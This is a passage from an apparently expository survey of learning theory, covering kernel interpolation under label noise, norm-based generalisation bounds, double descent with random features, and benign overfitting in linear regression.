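With 15,000 noisy images, the kernel interpolators are two to three percentage points above the 9% floor, and the nearest-neighbour rule is 12 points above it. The label that the nearest-neighbour rule copies may be wrong, and so may the test label. These two sources of noise alone give an error of about 17%. The kernel interpolators reproduce the same wrong training labels, but those labels hardly change most of their predictions on new images.

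The label noise went as high as 80%. At that level, the lowest possible error on MNIST is 72%, and guessing gives 90%. The kernel interpolators' error stayed close to the rising minimum as noise increased, and was still clearly below the error from guessing at 80% noise.

They also built two synthetic datasets with a known Bayes error. Each input has 50 coordinates. Only the first depends on the class, and the other 49 are uniformly random between −1 and 1. In the separable dataset, the first coordinate is normal with variance 1 and has mean 0 in one class and 10 in the other, so a threshold at 5 classifies practically every point correctly. The Gaussian-kernel interpolator matched this accuracy. It remained optimal with 1% label noise and was slightly worse than optimal with 10%.

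In the overlapping dataset, the two means are only two standard deviations apart, and the best threshold misclassifies 15.9% of points. The interpolator stayed within five percentage points of the optimum, with and without added noise. The authors call such results near-optimal, but when the optimal error is 15.9%, a five-point gap would mean nearly a third more errors than necessary. Their experiments cannot show whether more data would close the gap, and later theory found cases in which the excess risk levels off above zero.

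### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that neural networks took about three times as many epochs to fit entirely random labels as to fit the true ones. Belkin, Ma and Mandal repeated the test with kernels. The table shows how many epochs each kernel needed to classify all training examples correctly.

| Dataset | Laplacian, true labels | Laplacian, random labels | Gaussian, true labels | Gaussian, random labels |
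|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| SVHN | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

The Laplacian kernel fitted random labels almost as easily as true ones, much like a neural network. The Gaussian kernel, whose functions are far smoother, needed 44 times as many epochs to fit random labels as true ones on MNIST. On TIMIT it needed only about three times as many, probably because the true labels there are already noisy (the best published error at the time was above 30%).

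The two kernels had similar test errors, including with added label noise. Their errors should have differed clearly if good predictions depended on how hard it is to fit noise. The authors conclude that accuracy depends on the structure of the kernel and not on the ease of optimisation. They conjecture that what matters is that, in both kernels, similarity depends only on the distance between inputs.

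### Norms that grow while accuracy holds

On the separable synthetic dataset, adding 1% label noise made the solution's norm more than ten times larger, while accuracy stayed optimal. MNIST behaved similarly, with a large increase in the norm at 1% noise. On TIMIT and the overlapping dataset, which were already noisy, even 10% added noise made little difference to the norm.

Such a jump is to be expected from the two-point example in the first section, where changing the label of one of the two close neighbours multiplies the norm by 14. A few wrong labels among many close neighbours can therefore dominate the norm of the whole function.

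Belkin, Ma and Mandal prove that this growth is unavoidable for the Gaussian kernel. Let the inputs lie in a bounded region of d-dimensional space, and suppose that they do not fully determine the labels, which are 1 or −1. Let h be any function in the RKHS that classifies all n training points correctly and exceeds some margin t > 0 on a fixed share of them. With high probability,

‖h‖ > A·exp(B·n^(1/d)),

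where the positive constants A and B depend on t. The margin condition is necessary because multiplying a function by a tiny number keeps all its signs and makes its norm as small as one likes.

The proof concerns the ball of functions with norm below R. The ball's capacity, technically its fat-shattering dimension, is roughly the largest number of points on which its functions can produce every pattern of labels with a given margin γ. A classical theorem limits the gap between training loss and expected loss, for every function in the ball, to a small constant plus a multiple of √(capacity/n). A function that fits the noisy data has zero training loss, but noise keeps its expected loss above a positive level. The gap therefore cannot shrink to zero, so the capacity must grow at least in proportion to n. For the Gaussian kernel, the capacity is at most of the order of (log(R/γ))^d, so log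 R must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d).

The paper describes this growth as nearly exponential, which is accurate in one or two dimensions. In 50 dimensions, however, n^(1/50) rises only from 1.19 to 1.24 as n goes from 5,000 to 50,000. If A and B were both 1, the lower bound would not overtake even √n until about 10¹⁰⁴ data points. The norms in the 50-dimensional experiments did increase quickly with the amount of data, but the theorem alone doesn't explain the rate.

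The theorem matters because most guarantees for kernel methods at the time limited the difference between training and test error to an expression of the form

C₁ + C₂‖f‖^α/n^β.

If the norm grows faster than every power of n, this limit goes to infinity. The authors knew of a few guarantees that depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but none that applied to exact fits. At 80% noise on MNIST, a useful guarantee would also have to fall between 72% and 90%, so its constants could not be loose. The authors concluded that a new theory was needed that did not rely on the norm in this way.

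### Norms of different datasets and norms of different fits

Belkin, Ma and Mandal say that the minimum-norm solution has special properties that arbitrary interpolators lack. They also report "little connection between the solution norm and the classifier performance". These statements are compatible because the noise experiments compare the norms of solutions to different problems.

In the running example, the smallest-norm exact fit to the point (3, 4) has norm 2 when the label is 10 and norm 3 when noise changes the label to 15. The norm rises because the label changed, which does not make this fit a worse choice than the other exact fits to the new label, all of which have norms above 3. The weights (2, 1) have a norm of only 2.24, but they predict 10, so they do not fit the new label.

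The same applies to MNIST with 1% noise. Every exact fit to the noisy labels has a large norm, even the minimum-norm interpolator. Its good accuracy is evidence against guarantees that become useless when the norm is large, but it doesn't show whether an even larger norm would have made the predictions worse. Testing that requires comparing several exact fits to the same labels.

### Guarantees that depend on the norm

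The norm can grow and still give a useful guarantee, provided that it grows slowly enough. Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, consider data points that arrive one at a time. Before each new point, the minimum-norm interpolator of all earlier points predicts its label, 1 or −1. The number of mistakes on n points is at most

R²‖fₙ‖²,

where fₙ is the minimum-norm interpolator of all n points and R is the largest norm of any point's kernel function. The proof adds up the increases in squared norm, as in Raginsky and Recht's bound, but it needs no target function that fits all possible data. It holds for any labels, including random ones, as long as an exact fit exists. For independent draws from one distribution, the error rate averaged over training sets of increasing size is then at most about R²‖fₙ‖²/n, which goes to zero if the squared norm grows more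 slowly than n.

Liang and Recht show that this happens when the two classes overlap very little, but not when label noise is constant. If 5% of labels are wrong everywhere, their estimate of the norm gives an upper bound on the error rate of at least 19%, although the best classifier has an error rate of 5%. The bound is higher still if some training inputs are close together. Such a bound can be valid but too loose to explain near-optimal predictions.

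Learning theorists usually derive guarantees on test error by uniform convergence. They choose a set of functions, such as a norm ball, that very probably contains the learned one, and bound the gap between training and test error for all functions in the set at once. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives examples in which this method fails completely. Even when the set contains only classifiers that gradient descent produces, all with test error below a small ε, the resulting upper bound on test error is above 1 − ε.

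Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, analysed the failure in a linear regression problem simple enough to solve. The inputs have a few signal features, which determine the label apart from noise of variance σ², and very many junk features unrelated to it. Each junk feature has a tiny variance, and these variances add up to λ. The minimum-norm interpolator uses the junk features to fit the noise and weights the signal features as ridge regression would. If λ grows with n, but more slowly than n, the interpolator's excess risk goes to zero while its squared norm grows like σ²n/λ.

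A norm ball large enough to contain this interpolator also contains very bad predictors. In the worst case, the gap between training and test error is roughly the squared norm times the error in estimating the covariance of the inputs, and that estimation error shrinks only like √(λ/n). For λ = √n and n = 10,000, the squared norm is about 100σ² and the estimation error is about 0.1, so the gap is about 10σ², ignoring constant factors. With a million data points the gap grows to about 32σ², so the guarantee gets worse with more data.

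A smaller set of predictors does not help if the guarantee has to limit the gap between training error and error on new data in both directions. If all the features are junk, reversing the sign of every one in the training set produces an altered set exactly as probable as the original. A predictor that fits the altered set gives −y wherever the original label is y, so its average squared error on the original set is 4σ². Its error on new data is close to σ², so the gap is about 3σ². Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro extend this argument to a wide range of interpolation methods. They also point out that the failure is harmless, since the predictor does better on new data than on the training set, and that the argument does not rule out a guarantee in one direction only.

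### Guarantees for exact fits only

The remedy that Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro propose is to consider only the functions in the norm ball that fit the training data exactly. This removes predictors with a large training error, such as the one in the sign-reversal argument. Let ŵ be the minimum-norm interpolator and κ the largest variance of the inputs along any direction in the null space. Among exact fits with norm at most B, the highest test error is then close to

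(test error of ŵ) + κ(B² − ‖ŵ‖²).

In the junk-feature problem, κ is about λ/n. If the norm limit B is α times the minimum norm, the highest test error among exact fits approaches α²σ². In the limit, an exact fit with a norm 10% above the minimum has an error of at most 1.21σ², and one with twice the minimum norm can reach 4σ².

This formula compares different exact fits to the same dataset, which the 2018 norm measurements did not do. However, it gives the worst case for a given norm, and other exact fits with that norm may predict well. The exact fit with the lowest test error generally has a slightly larger norm than the minimum.

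Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with normally distributed inputs of any covariance Σ. With high probability, every exact fit of norm at most B has a test error of at most about

B²·trace(Σ)/n,

provided that B is no smaller than the norm of the true weights. They also prove that the minimum-norm interpolator has a norm of at most about ‖β‖ + σ√(n/trace(Σ)) if the inputs vary by similar amounts in far more than n directions. The first term is the norm of the true weights, and the second is the cost of memorising the noise.

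Together the two results explain how the norm can grow without harm. Take σ² = 1 and trace(Σ) = 100, and ignore the true weights. With 10,000 data points the squared norm is about 100, and the guarantee is 100·100/10,000 = 1, which equals the noise variance. With 40,000 points the guarantee is still 1, because the squared norm has also quadrupled, to about 400.

The calculation fails if the bound has a constant factor above 1. A similar guarantee, for predictors with any training error, had existed since 2010, but it had a factor of 200,000·log³n. For n = 10,000, that guarantee only limits the test error to about 156 million times the noise variance. *Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) reduced the factor to 1 for normally distributed inputs. The result also covers predictors that fit the training data only approximately, which is the usual case in practice.

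Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, had meanwhile proved a result that seems to rule out such guarantees. They consider bounds on the excess risk that depend only on the learned predictor, the number of data points and the required confidence. If such a bound is valid for a broad range of distributions and does not worsen rapidly with more data, it must sometimes exceed a positive constant even though the true excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator goes to zero.

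Bartlett and Long's proof uses two data sources that produce practically the same predictors. In the first, new inputs never repeat a training input, and fitting the noise does no harm. In the second, new inputs often repeat training inputs, so memorised noise causes errors. An error bound that holds for both must therefore be too high for the first. Koehler and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to their own bound, because their bound uses the fact that the training error is zero and limits the total test error rather than the excess over the noise.

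The dispute is settled in favour of norm-based guarantees only for a limited class of problems. Koehler and colleagues showed that the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights can approach the Bayes risk when the inputs are normally distributed. For some norms, this assumption is essential. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives a counterexample in which each input coordinate is a random sign times a constant. With probability at least one fifth, the same interpolator then has an excess risk of at least σ²·log(n)/9, which grows with the amount of data. The paper also proves that normality is not necessary for the Euclidean norm and many others.

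The kernel experiments are outside this class because the features of a Gaussian kernel are all functions of the same few inputs and are not normally distributed. In a fixed number of dimensions, the lower bound of Belkin, Ma and Mandal shows that the squared norm eventually grows faster than n, so a guarantee proportional to ‖f‖²/n diverges even if it applies only to exact fits. *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (2021) calculates guarantees for a kernel interpolator. A classic norm-based guarantee was too weak to be informative, and so was a new one about ten times tighter. The only informative guarantee was for randomly drawn classifiers, not for the interpolator.

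### Exact fits that the experiments left out

Belkin, Ma and Mandal never trained an interpolator with a deliberately large norm. Both of their training methods lead to the minimum-norm interpolator, so the close agreement between the methods confirms the computation but does not show that a small norm improves generalisation.

The 2018 results show that the minimum-norm interpolator performs well, but not that it performs better than other exact fits, because they include no fits of larger norm for comparison. Such fits would have been straightforward to construct. One could take a random function from the RKHS and subtract the minimum-norm function that agrees with it at the training inputs. The remainder is zero at every training input, so adding multiples of it to the interpolator gives exact fits of any larger norm. Muscarnera and colleagues later did something similar with linear models.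 Later experiments that vary model size come closer to such a comparison.

A few results allow partial comparisons. On the separable synthetic data, the classifier that stopped at zero classification error had a smaller norm than the exact fit and the same accuracy, but it did not reproduce the numerical labels. The nearest-neighbour rule also fits the training data exactly, but it did much worse on MNIST than the kernel interpolators. Its predictions jump between values, so it has no finite norm under either kernel. However, it differs from the kernel interpolators in many other ways, so the norm may not be the reason it did worse.

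Comparing the two kernels gives mixed results. Every function in the Gaussian RKHS also has a finite Laplacian norm, so the Gaussian interpolator is an exact fit with a larger Laplacian norm than the Laplacian interpolator, which has the smallest of any exact fit. The Gaussian interpolator still made fewer errors on MNIST, 1.24% against 1.57%, but it made more on CIFAR-10, 51.56% against 48.75%. The size of the difference in Laplacian norm was not reported.

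*How abundant are good interpolators?* (Chen and El Alaoui, 2026) studies linear classifiers rather than kernel machines, and compares the typical classifier that fits the training data exactly with the one that gradient descent finds. It assumes a fixed signal strength and far fewer data points than dimensions. Under these assumptions, all but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the training data have almost the same test error. In a wide range of settings, gradient descent finds a clearly better classifier than the typical one. As the signal becomes stronger, the typical classifier also improves, and it matters less which exact fit is chosen. The classifiers all have the same length, since rescaling a linear classifier does not change its predictions, so the result concerns which classifier gradient descent selects and not the norm directly.

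Some experiments on neural networks provide evidence to the contrary. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites several in which randomly sampled networks that fit the training data exactly predicted about as well as those found by stochastic gradient descent.

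## Test error and norm as the number of features grows

Adding features to a model can produce exact fits of different norms to the same labels, which the 2018 kernel experiments did not include. Belkin and colleagues studied such models in a 2018 preprint, published in a journal in 2019. They kept the training data fixed, added features, and recorded the test error and norm at each model size.

In the pattern called double descent, test error first falls and then rises as the number of features grows, as in the U-shaped curve shown in textbooks. It peaks at the interpolation threshold, the model size at which an exact fit to the training data first becomes possible, and then falls again.

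### Random features on MNIST

The main experiment used 10,000 training images from MNIST. Each feature is a wave across the space of images,

φ(x; v) = exp(i⟨v, x⟩),

where ⟨v, x⟩ is the inner product of the image x with a vector v, and i is the imaginary unit. Belkin and colleagues drew each v from a normal distribution and then left it unchanged, so training set only the coefficient of each wave. They fitted these random Fourier features by least squares. With more than 10,000 features, they computed the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest Euclidean norm.

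If the entries of v have standard deviation 1/s, the average of φ(x; v) times the complex conjugate of φ(z; v) approaches the Gaussian kernel of width s (5 for MNIST) as the number of features grows. In the limit of infinitely many features, the model is therefore a kernel interpolator like those in the previous section.

Test error followed the usual U-shaped curve up to 10,000 features. At exactly 10,000, the classifier fitted every training image but had no predictive ability. With more features, the error dropped steeply and ended below the lowest point of the U. The norm also peaked at 10,000 features and then declined. The kernel interpolator had a lower test error than any model with finitely many features.

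### Why the norm peaks at the threshold

At the threshold there are as many coefficients as equations, so only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and its norm can be large. In a small example, two training points have the labels 1 and 2. The first feature is 1 at both points, the second is 1 and 1.1, and the third is 1 and −1.

| Features used | Weights | Norm | Fit to the two labels |
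|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 | Wrong by 0.5 at each point |
| First and second | (−9, 10) | 13.5 | Exact |
| All three | (0.70, 0.76, −0.46) | 1.13 | Exact |

With two features, the second feature differs by only 0.1 between the points while the labels differ by 1, so its weight must be 10. The third feature separates the points easily, which allows exact fits with much smaller norms, although the old solution is still available as (−9, 10, 0). In general, any exact fit remains exact when a new feature is added with a weight of zero, so adding features can never increase the smallest coefficient norm.

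According to Belkin and colleagues, the second descent occurs because a model with more features can fit the data exactly in more ways, so its smallest-norm fit comes closer to the smallest-norm function of the kernel. Just below the threshold, a model must use features that are barely present in the data to fit the labels almost perfectly, which inflates the norm.

Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, give the general formula for the squared norm,

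‖w‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/sᵢ²,

where the sᵢ are the nonzero singular values of the data matrix, which measure how strongly the training inputs extend along perpendicular directions, and cᵢ is the component of the labels along the matching direction. A random matrix with as many columns as rows usually has a singular value close to zero, and dividing by its square makes the norm explode. In the example, the third feature raises the smaller singular value from 0.05 to 1.41.

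However, coefficient norms are not directly comparable between models with different numbers of features. Replacing each feature with four identical copies that share its weight equally halves the norm without changing the function. Multiplying the norm by √N, where N is the number of features, removes this effect.

### Other features, other data and a neural network

Belkin and colleagues made this correction in a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points. The features were random ReLU functions, max(v₁x + v₂, 0), which are zero on one side of a kink and linear on the other. The smallest-norm exact fit had a scaled norm of about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000. Both curves consist of straight pieces and pass through all ten points, but the one with the smaller norm looks much smoother. Without the correction, the norms would be about 110 and 2.5, so the increase in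 features alone would have made the norm fall by a further factor of ten. The illustration does not include test error.

The MNIST pattern recurred with random Fourier features on 10,000 examples each from CIFAR-10, SVHN, TIMIT and 20 Newsgroups, and with random ReLU features on MNIST and SVHN. Each time the peak was at 10,000 features. The ReLU models for SVHN used a tiny ridge penalty (4·10⁻⁶) to keep the computation stable near the threshold, so they are only approximately minimum-norm interpolators. The authors ran each random-feature experiment once because they found the results highly consistent.

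They also trained all the weights of neural networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. A network with ten outputs has to match ten numbers per image, so the threshold is at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units. Test error peaked there and fell again in larger networks.

The networks' training procedure also changed at the threshold. Below it, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, used a step size that shrank over time, and stopped training once it classified every training image correctly. Above it, each network started from random weights and trained for 6,000 epochs with a constant step size. When every network started from random weights, the results varied more, but the double descent was still visible. These experiments did not measure a norm, and what network training minimises is a separate question.

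### A model on the circle with one fixed norm

Belkin and colleagues also built a synthetic model in which the same norm applies to models of every size. Its features are the periodic functions

eₖ(x) = exp(i(k − 1)x), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

on the interval from 0 to 2π. The first is constant, and later ones oscillate faster. Each k has a probability pₖ proportional to 1/k². To build a model with N features, the authors drew values of k from this distribution until they had N different ones.

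The target function is the sum of all pₖeₖ, so its coefficients are also proportional to 1/k². The inputs are random choices from 4,096 equally spaced points, and each label is the target's value plus normally distributed noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, the mean square of the target divided by the noise variance, was either infinite (no noise) or 20. Once an exact fit was possible, the authors chose the one with the smallest value of

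‖h‖² = Σₖ |αₖ|²/pₖ,

where αₖ is the coefficient of eₖ. The factor 1/pₖ grows like k², so a coefficient on the tenth function costs 100 times as much as the same coefficient on the first. The target has a squared norm of Σ pₖ²/pₖ = Σ pₖ = 1.

With 256 training points, the test error and the norm, averaged over 20 repetitions, both peaked at 256 features and then fell, with and without label noise. The largest models had a lower test error than the best small model. Training sets of 64 to 2,048 points gave similar curves. A peak can occur without label noise because a model with 256 features usually lacks some of the functions in the target, and the missing part acts like noise.

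If features are added one at a time, adding more past the threshold cannot increase the norm, so only the fall in test error is informative. The design also favours choosing the smallest norm, because the same numbers pₖ determine the target's coefficients, the chance of drawing each feature and how much using that feature adds to the norm. A target consisting of e₁₀₀ alone would have a squared norm of about 16,400 instead of 1, and few models would include that function.

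### Does the smaller norm cause the smaller error?

Past the threshold, the models in the MNIST experiment all fit the same training labels exactly, and those with smaller norms predict better. But adding features also lets a model represent more functions, so a larger model might predict better because it can represent the target more closely. Separating the effect of the norm from this one requires holding the features fixed and varying the norm, as Muscarnera and colleagues later did for linear models.

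Models with different numbers of features are also measured by different norms. The coefficient norm of a model with N features is the norm for the kernel those features define, and it approaches the Gaussian kernel's norm only as N grows. A finite sum of waves does not decay at large distances, so it has no finite Gaussian norm. The approximation theorem in the same study's appendix requires a finite Gaussian norm, so it covers the kernel interpolator but none of the finite models on the MNIST curve.

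Later theory shows that the parallel fall in error and norm is no accident. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, analysed minimum-norm regression with random features in the limit of large models and datasets. For n data points and p features, with p above n, the squared norm is proportional to

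p/(p − n),

with the features scaled so that sizes are comparable. It is 11 times its limiting value at p = 1.1n, twice that value at p = 2n, and only 11% above it at p = 10n. The excess risk is a constant plus a multiple of the squared norm, and neither the constant nor the multiple depends on p. If the inputs vary equally in exactly 2n directions, for example, the excess risk equals the squared norm.

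For a given training set, the norm predicts how test error changes as features are added. But the formula compares models of different sizes, so it does not show that the norm causes the change. The prediction also fails across the interpolation threshold, because a model with fewer features than data points can have the same norm as one with more, and the smaller model then has higher test error.

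The relation between norm and test error can reverse when the amount of data changes. Wang and colleagues give an example of linear regression with 500 equally variable inputs, true weights of squared norm 10 and a noise variance of 1. With 342 training points, the minimum-norm interpolator has a squared norm of about 9 and an excess risk of about 5.3. As the number of points falls further, the norm shrinks towards zero while the risk rises towards 10, because the predictor has learned almost nothing.

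### Counting parameters differently

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the horizontal axis of a double descent plot combines two kinds of growth. Their simplest case is decision trees, for which Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent on MNIST. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more full-sized trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the two separately, error was U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves and fell steadily with the number of trees, so neither curve had a second descent. The second descent in the original plot began where the experimenters switched from adding leaves to adding trees, so switching earlier could move the peak or remove it.

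Random-feature regression contains a similar switch, though it is harder to see. With more features than data points, the minimum-norm fit gives the same predictions as a procedure in two steps:

1. Find the n perpendicular directions that the n training inputs span in the space of features, without using the labels.
2. Fit the labels by ordinary least squares, with one coefficient for each direction.

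The number of fitted coefficients therefore stops growing at n, and further features only improve the directions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of directions and the number of extra features independently on MNIST, keeping only the directions in which the data vary most. Error was U-shaped in the number of directions when the number of extra features was fixed, and it fell as extra features were added when the number of directions was fixed. By alternating between increasing one and increasing the other, they could create several peaks in the error and put them almost anywhere. A second descent also occurred in models that never fit the training data exactly.

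An effective parameter count can replace the raw one. Each prediction in these models is a weighted sum of the n training labels. If s(x) is the vector of weights for a new input x, the effective number of parameters is n times the average of ‖s(x)‖² over the test inputs. For a rule that averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours, this is n/k. Label noise of variance σ² contributes σ²‖s(x)‖² to the variance of a prediction, so the effective number measures sensitivity to noise. Past the interpolation threshold, it falls as features are added, and test error plotted against it is U-shaped again.

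This reinterpretation removes the apparent conflict with the textbooks without weakening the case for the smallest norm. The minimum-norm rule confines the fit to the n directions that the data span, whereas every other exact fit adds a null-space component. The analysis also shows that the choice between exact fits matters only at inputs outside the training set. All exact fits reproduce the same labels at the training inputs, so they would have the same error on new labels drawn for those inputs.

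Wang and colleagues object that the effective count does not depend on the labels. It can track the variance of the predictions, but not the error from features of the target that the model fails to capture, so it is a poor guide when that error dominates. They prefer the norm, which does depend on the labels, but do not claim that it is the best measure of complexity.

### Curves without a peak, and curves with many

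According to Li and Sonthalia, Nakkiran and colleagues showed in 2020 that the peak in linear regression shrinks as the ridge penalty rises from zero and disappears when the penalty reaches its best value. The peak is therefore a defect of unpenalised fits at model sizes where few exact fits exist. The MNIST curves show that a large unpenalised model can beat a small one, but not that exact fitting beats a tuned penalty.

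The norm can also peak when test error does not. In one of Li and Sonthalia's models, each input is a signal along one direction plus noise, and the label depends only on the signal. With 1,000 training points and a ridge penalty of 1, the norm of the solution peaks at about 500 input dimensions, but test error has no peak because most of the error comes from bias. These solutions are not interpolators, so the example does not contradict the account of the second descent.

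Another of their examples has no penalty, and its peak lies below the usual threshold. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training inputs lie along one line, while the other 800 are random in every direction. The error and the norm then peak at about 800 features, where the model still cannot fit all the noisy labels. Together, the 200 inputs cover only one direction, so they do little to raise the smallest singular value.

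In *Multiple Descent*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study linear regression, adding features one at a time and computing the minimum-norm fit at each step. They prove that, from n + 8 features onwards, the expected test error can be made to follow any sequence of rises and falls by choosing the distribution of the features. Adding a feature with a suitable normal distribution lowers the error, while adding one whose values cluster around zero and two opposite extremes can raise it by any amount.

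The simplest version of the theorem shows that expected error can rise as features are added even when the coefficient norm does not. The true weights are all zero, so the labels are pure noise and stay the same as features are added. For the reason given earlier, the norm of the fit can't increase, so this holds for every rise in the error curve. Very large rises come from rare training sets in which the new feature is close to zero for every example. The fit then gives that feature a small weight, which causes a huge error when the feature has an extreme value in a new input.

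Chen and colleagues note that such curves are rare outside deliberate constructions, and conclude that a curve's shape depends on how the data interact with the learning method's inductive bias. A falling norm is good evidence of falling error for features like those in the MNIST experiment, but not for arbitrary features.

### Where the debate stands

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) treats double descent as less surprising than it seemed in 2018. It traces the phenomenon to work by Manfred Opper about three decades before the paper that named it, and demonstrates it in both a linear model and ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. It explains double descent by arguing that larger models have more flat solutions, so training finds them more easily. Around a flat solution, the weights can change in many directions without increasing the training loss. In a linear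 model with squared error, however, the loss has the same curvature around every exact fit, so flatness does not distinguish between them. Which fit is chosen depends instead on the norm or on the starting weights.

The peak also matters less in practice than its fame suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent should not be expected under common training practices such as early stopping, which may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find it. Belkin and colleagues had anticipated part of this, estimating that a network would need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet (about a million images in a thousand classes), more than many networks then in use had.

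The connection between norm and error is less clear for neural networks, which Curth and colleagues deliberately left out. Wang and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, with 10% to 30% of the labels randomised, and compared four measures of size. Test loss showed a double descent, but the sum of the squared weights kept growing with the size of the network, even where the loss was falling. The squared distance between the trained weights and their starting values fell slightly beyond the threshold, but eventually seemed to rise again. Only the path norm rose up to the threshold and fell steadily beyond it, as the coefficient norm does in random-feature models. The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs after squaring every weight and setting every input to 1.

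## Linear regression with noisy labels: when fitting the noise is harmless

Kernel and random-feature models can memorise wrong labels and still predict well. Linear regression is simple enough that we can derive when this happens and how much the memorised noise increases the prediction error. As before, the labels are y = xᵀβ + ε, with noise of variance σ², and the excess risk is the sum of a bias from missed signal and a variance from memorised noise.

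### Inputs that vary equally in every direction

Hastie and colleagues start with inputs whose p coordinates are independent and all have variance 1. Let g = p/n be the number of features per training point. If g is above 1 and stays fixed while n and p grow, the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator approaches

‖β‖²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1).

The first term is the error from missing the part of the signal that lies in the null space. The second is the error from fitting the noise, and it shrinks as g rises. The table gives both terms for ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1.

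| Features per training point | Missed signal | Memorised noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.23 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 0.01 | 4.96 |

Always predicting zero gives an excess risk of 5. The interpolator does better only with more than 1.25 features per training point. Its excess risk is lowest at about 1.81 features per point and rises steadily beyond that. With 100 features per point, the noise adds almost nothing to the risk, but the training inputs capture only 1% of the signal, so the interpolator does little better than predicting zero. If ‖β‖² is no larger than σ², the interpolator is worse than predicting zero whenever there are more features than training points.

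Extra features alone therefore do not make the method generalise well. If the whole signal depended on half as many features as there are training points, ordinary least squares on those features would have an excess risk of 1.

When the inputs are normally distributed, the noise term is also a lower bound on the average excess risk of every other exact fit. Any exact fit w satisfies X(w − β) = ε, where ε now lists the noise in all n labels. For any invertible input covariance, the smallest excess risk this equation allows averages σ²n/(p − n − 1), which approaches σ²/(g − 1). With 1.1 features per point, no rule for choosing among exact fits can achieve an average excess risk below about 10σ². When all variances are equal, noise contributes only this minimum to the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk, and the rest comes from missed signal.

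Adding features can also capture signal that a smaller model misses. Hastie and colleagues study this case with a model that includes only some of the relevant features, so the omitted ones act as extra label noise. If the omitted features carry a share 1/(1 + g) of the signal, and the total signal and noise are the same as before, no unpenalised model with fewer features than data points beats predicting zero. The best model is an interpolator with between five and six features per data point. Its error above the label noise is about 4.62, which is less than 8% better than predicting zero.

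### The benign overfitting theorem

Much lower errors are possible if the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. Bartlett and colleagues cover any covariance matrix, with eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, each of which is the variance of the inputs along one direction. For the directions that remain after the first k, they define two effective ranks:

rₖ = (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …)/μₖ₊₁,

Rₖ = (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …)²/(μₖ₊₁² + μₖ₊₂² + …).

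Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions if those directions have equal variances, and are smaller if a few of them dominate. The second rank is at least as large as the first and at most the square of the first.

The split point k* is the smallest k for which rₖ ≥ b·n, where b is a constant above 1. It separates k* strong directions from a tail of weak ones. Let R* be the second effective rank at the split point. If k* is below a fixed fraction of n, the expected cost of the memorised noise is, up to constant factors,

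σ²(k*/n + n/R*).

The first part is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy labels, and the second is the error from using the tail to fit the noise. If k* is too large, or no split point exists, the expected excess risk is at least a fixed fraction of σ².

Controlling the error from missed signal requires a separate condition. When r₀ is below n, this error is at most a constant times ‖β‖²μ₁√(r₀/n), apart from a term that depends on the required confidence. Here r₀ is the total variance of the inputs divided by the largest variance in any direction. Overfitting is benign, meaning that the excess risk goes to zero as the amount of data grows, if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R* all go to zero.

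The proof assumes that the best predictor is linear, and that the components of the inputs along the eigenvectors are independent and rarely take extreme values. In *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, Tsigler and Bartlett (2020) later dropped the independence assumption for their main upper bounds, which extends the theory to many kernel problems.

### Four sets of eigenvalues

The table applies the theorem to 100 training points. The proof does not give a value for the constant b, so the table uses b = 10 for illustration.

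| Eigenvalues | Split point k* | Noise term k*/n + n/R* | r₀/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Five of 1, then 10,000 of 0.001 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | none | does not apply | 0.02 |
| The same, plus 0.001 in each of 10,000 directions | 7 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The first row is the equal-variance case again. The noise is harmless, but r₀/n is 100, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the signal.

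In the second row, the first effective rank stays between 11 and 15 until all five strong directions are removed. The remaining directions have a total variance of 10,000·0.001 = 10, so r₅ = 10/0.001 = 10,000, which is far above b·n = 1,000. The split point is therefore 5. The squared eigenvalues of the tail sum to 0.01, so R₅ = 10²/0.01 = 10,000. The noise term is 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.06, so memorising the noise adds error equal to about 6% of the noise variance, up to constants. A sharper approximation for unequal variances, from Hastie and colleagues, gives about 5.3% here.

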